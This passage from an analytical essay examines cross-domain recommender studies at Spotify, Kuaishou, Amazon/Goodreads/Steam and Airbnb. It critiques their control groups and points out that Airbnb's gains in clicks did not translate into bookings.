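Spotify's effect is far larger than the others, but the control groups differed too much to show that music predicts podcasts better than short videos predict live streams. Spotify's control group got the same podcasts as everyone else of their country, age and gender, whereas Kuaishou's existing system presumably already used each user's viewing history. Nazari and colleagues also report the increase only as a percentage of the control group's listening. If people who have never tried podcasts listen very little, a 50% increase could be a few minutes.

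### Learning the connection from other users

The people in Spotify's trial had given no feedback on podcasts, but Nazari and colleagues developed the model using data from 17 million users who followed at least one. The model was a neural network that learned to predict which podcasts each user followed. Its inputs were the artists and genres the user had played over 90 days, a summary of their musical taste based on playlists, and their age, gender and country.

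In a test on about 200,000 other users, the top recommendation was a podcast the user followed in 16.6% of cases. The figure was 10.4% when recommendations were based on what was popular in the user's country and demographic group. A model that used the music data without demographics reached 16.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the music data.

In the paper's examples, followers of a church's podcast listened to Christian worship music, and people who liked Latin music got recommendations for podcasts in Spanish. These examples suggest that the network learned associations between music and podcasts that come from a listener's language, religion and interests. Such associations can hold even if people want different things from a podcast than from a song.

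This kind of learning also works when preferences reverse, as with the earlier user who dislikes formality in code and likes it in letters. Suppose half of all users are like that and the other half have the opposite tastes. Suppose also that the source data clearly show each user's taste in code. A system that applies this taste to letters unchanged will predict 27% of choices correctly. A system with no data about the individual will predict 50%, and one trained on other users' choices in both settings will learn the reversal and predict 73%. In a live trial, the system that learned the reversal would do much better than the one with no data about the individual, although no user has the same preference in both settings.

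Kuaishou's method also learns the connection from people who use both kinds of content. Zhang and colleagues train it in these steps:

1. Find pairs of a short video and a live stream that the same users engaged with in the same period.
2. Have a large model describe both items and judge whether they match in field, main subject and topic.
3. Train a smaller model to reproduce the descriptions.
4. Train the smaller model further, so that it gives the items in a pair similar vectors. A separate vector for each item absorbs whatever does not carry over.
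5. Average the vectors of the videos that a user has watched, and recommend the live streams with the most similar vectors.

In a test on past data, the live stream that the user chose was among the top ten recommendations 2.54% of the time. The rate fell to 2.49% without training on the large model's descriptions of the content (step 3), and to 1.01% without training on the behaviour of people who used both formats (step 4). Other users' choices in the target setting therefore contributed much more than the large model's descriptions.

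Zhang and colleagues also analyzed users who had no positive live-stream activity, such as a follow or a gift, in the previous six days. These made up 14.65% of the test users, and the method's advantage over the best alternative was larger for them than for active users. This supports using short-video data when recent live-stream data are missing. But these users were not necessarily new, and the test included only people who engaged with a live stream on the seventh day, so the result does not cover those who didn't. The live trial did not report results for inactive users.

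Transfer can help even when the two settings don't have the same users. Mayo, Unger and Bauman (2026), in *Breaking the 'Information Silo'*, transferred information between Amazon Books, the reading site Goodreads and the games store Steam, treating their users as separate. A language model described each user's habits in terms that apply to both books and games. For each target user, the method then found source users with similar descriptions and gave the recommender a summary of them. This improved three standard recommenders, although no individual's preferences could have carried over. The gains depended mainly on how dense the target data were, and transfer from games to books was not consistently worse than transfer between more similar settings.

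Companies could learn more by adding two groups to a trial. One group would get recommendations based on the source history of another person of the same age, gender and country. The PReF and FSPO studies also lacked this control. The other group would get recommendations from a model that applies source preferences unchanged, which would show whether preferences are the same in both settings or only related. None of the three companies reported such a comparison.

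In the experiments in *Beyond Knowledge Transfer* (2026), linking the same users' records across the source and target settings consistently made their recommendations less diverse. The reduction was generally larger when the system had less of a user's target history.

### Clicks that do not lead to bookings

Airbnb's trials test whether a preference learned from clicks on one page holds on another. Guy and colleagues collected data for five weeks by showing home page visitors a randomly chosen suitable photo 10% of the time. They trained a model to predict which of two photos would get more clicks, and it was right for 68% of pairs, compared with 57% for the host's own choice. They then used it in search without training it on search clicks.

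The photo-selection system increased clicks by 1.5% on the home page and by 0.32% in search, so part of what makes a photo attractive seems to carry over. But the control group saw the host's photo, so the gain in search reflects both the click model and the filters that removed unsuitable photos. A random choice among the remaining photos would have been a better control for measuring transfer. The gain may be smaller in search because guests' tastes differ there, or because photos matter less to someone who has already chosen a destination and dates. Guy and colleagues did not test a model trained on search clicks.

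The increase in visitors who made a booking was only 0.075%, and the confidence interval includes zero. Guy and colleagues found that the extra engagement mostly moved bookings from one property to another. Suppose 1,000 visitors make 20 bookings whichever photos they see. If a better photo moves two of those bookings from one house to another, the total is still 20. The trial could detect this because it randomly assigned visitors and counted their bookings at all properties. A comparison between properties with new photos and properties with old ones would have counted the two bookings as a gain.

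Clicks can transfer without bookings because they answer different questions. A click shows which property a person wants to look at next, and a booking shows where they want to stay. The number of bookings is

visitors × clicks per visitor × bookings per click.

By the trial's central estimates, clicks rose by 0.32% and the number of visitors who booked rose by 0.075%, so bookings per click fell by about 0.24%. An attractive living room photo can draw a click from a guest who needs a pool and leaves when there isn't one. The model may have predicted such clicks correctly, but it had no information about bookings.

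The other search trial used the same click model but first limited the photos to those that matched the guest's search. It covered seven filters, including pools, hot tubs and waterfront properties. A guest who filtered for pools would see a photo of the pool, even if a photo of the living room would have drawn more clicks. Clicks did not rise significantly, but 0.35% more visitors booked. Guy and colleagues conclude that matching photos to the search can matter more than maximizing clicks.

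The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gain in bookings is barely significant, and it exceeds the gain in the other search trial by only about 1.3 standard errors. The two trials also covered different searches and periods. To compare the methods fairly, Airbnb would have to take visitors who use the same filters and randomly assign each visitor to one of the two methods.

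Purchases can also rise without a similar rise in clicks. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) reports live tests in an online shop where a new recommender raised the share of users who went on to buy by 1.6–4.4% on several parts of the site, while the click rate stayed almost flat. Judged by clicks, the new recommender would have shown almost no benefit. In Airbnb's first search trial, judging by clicks would have led the company to expect more bookings than it got.
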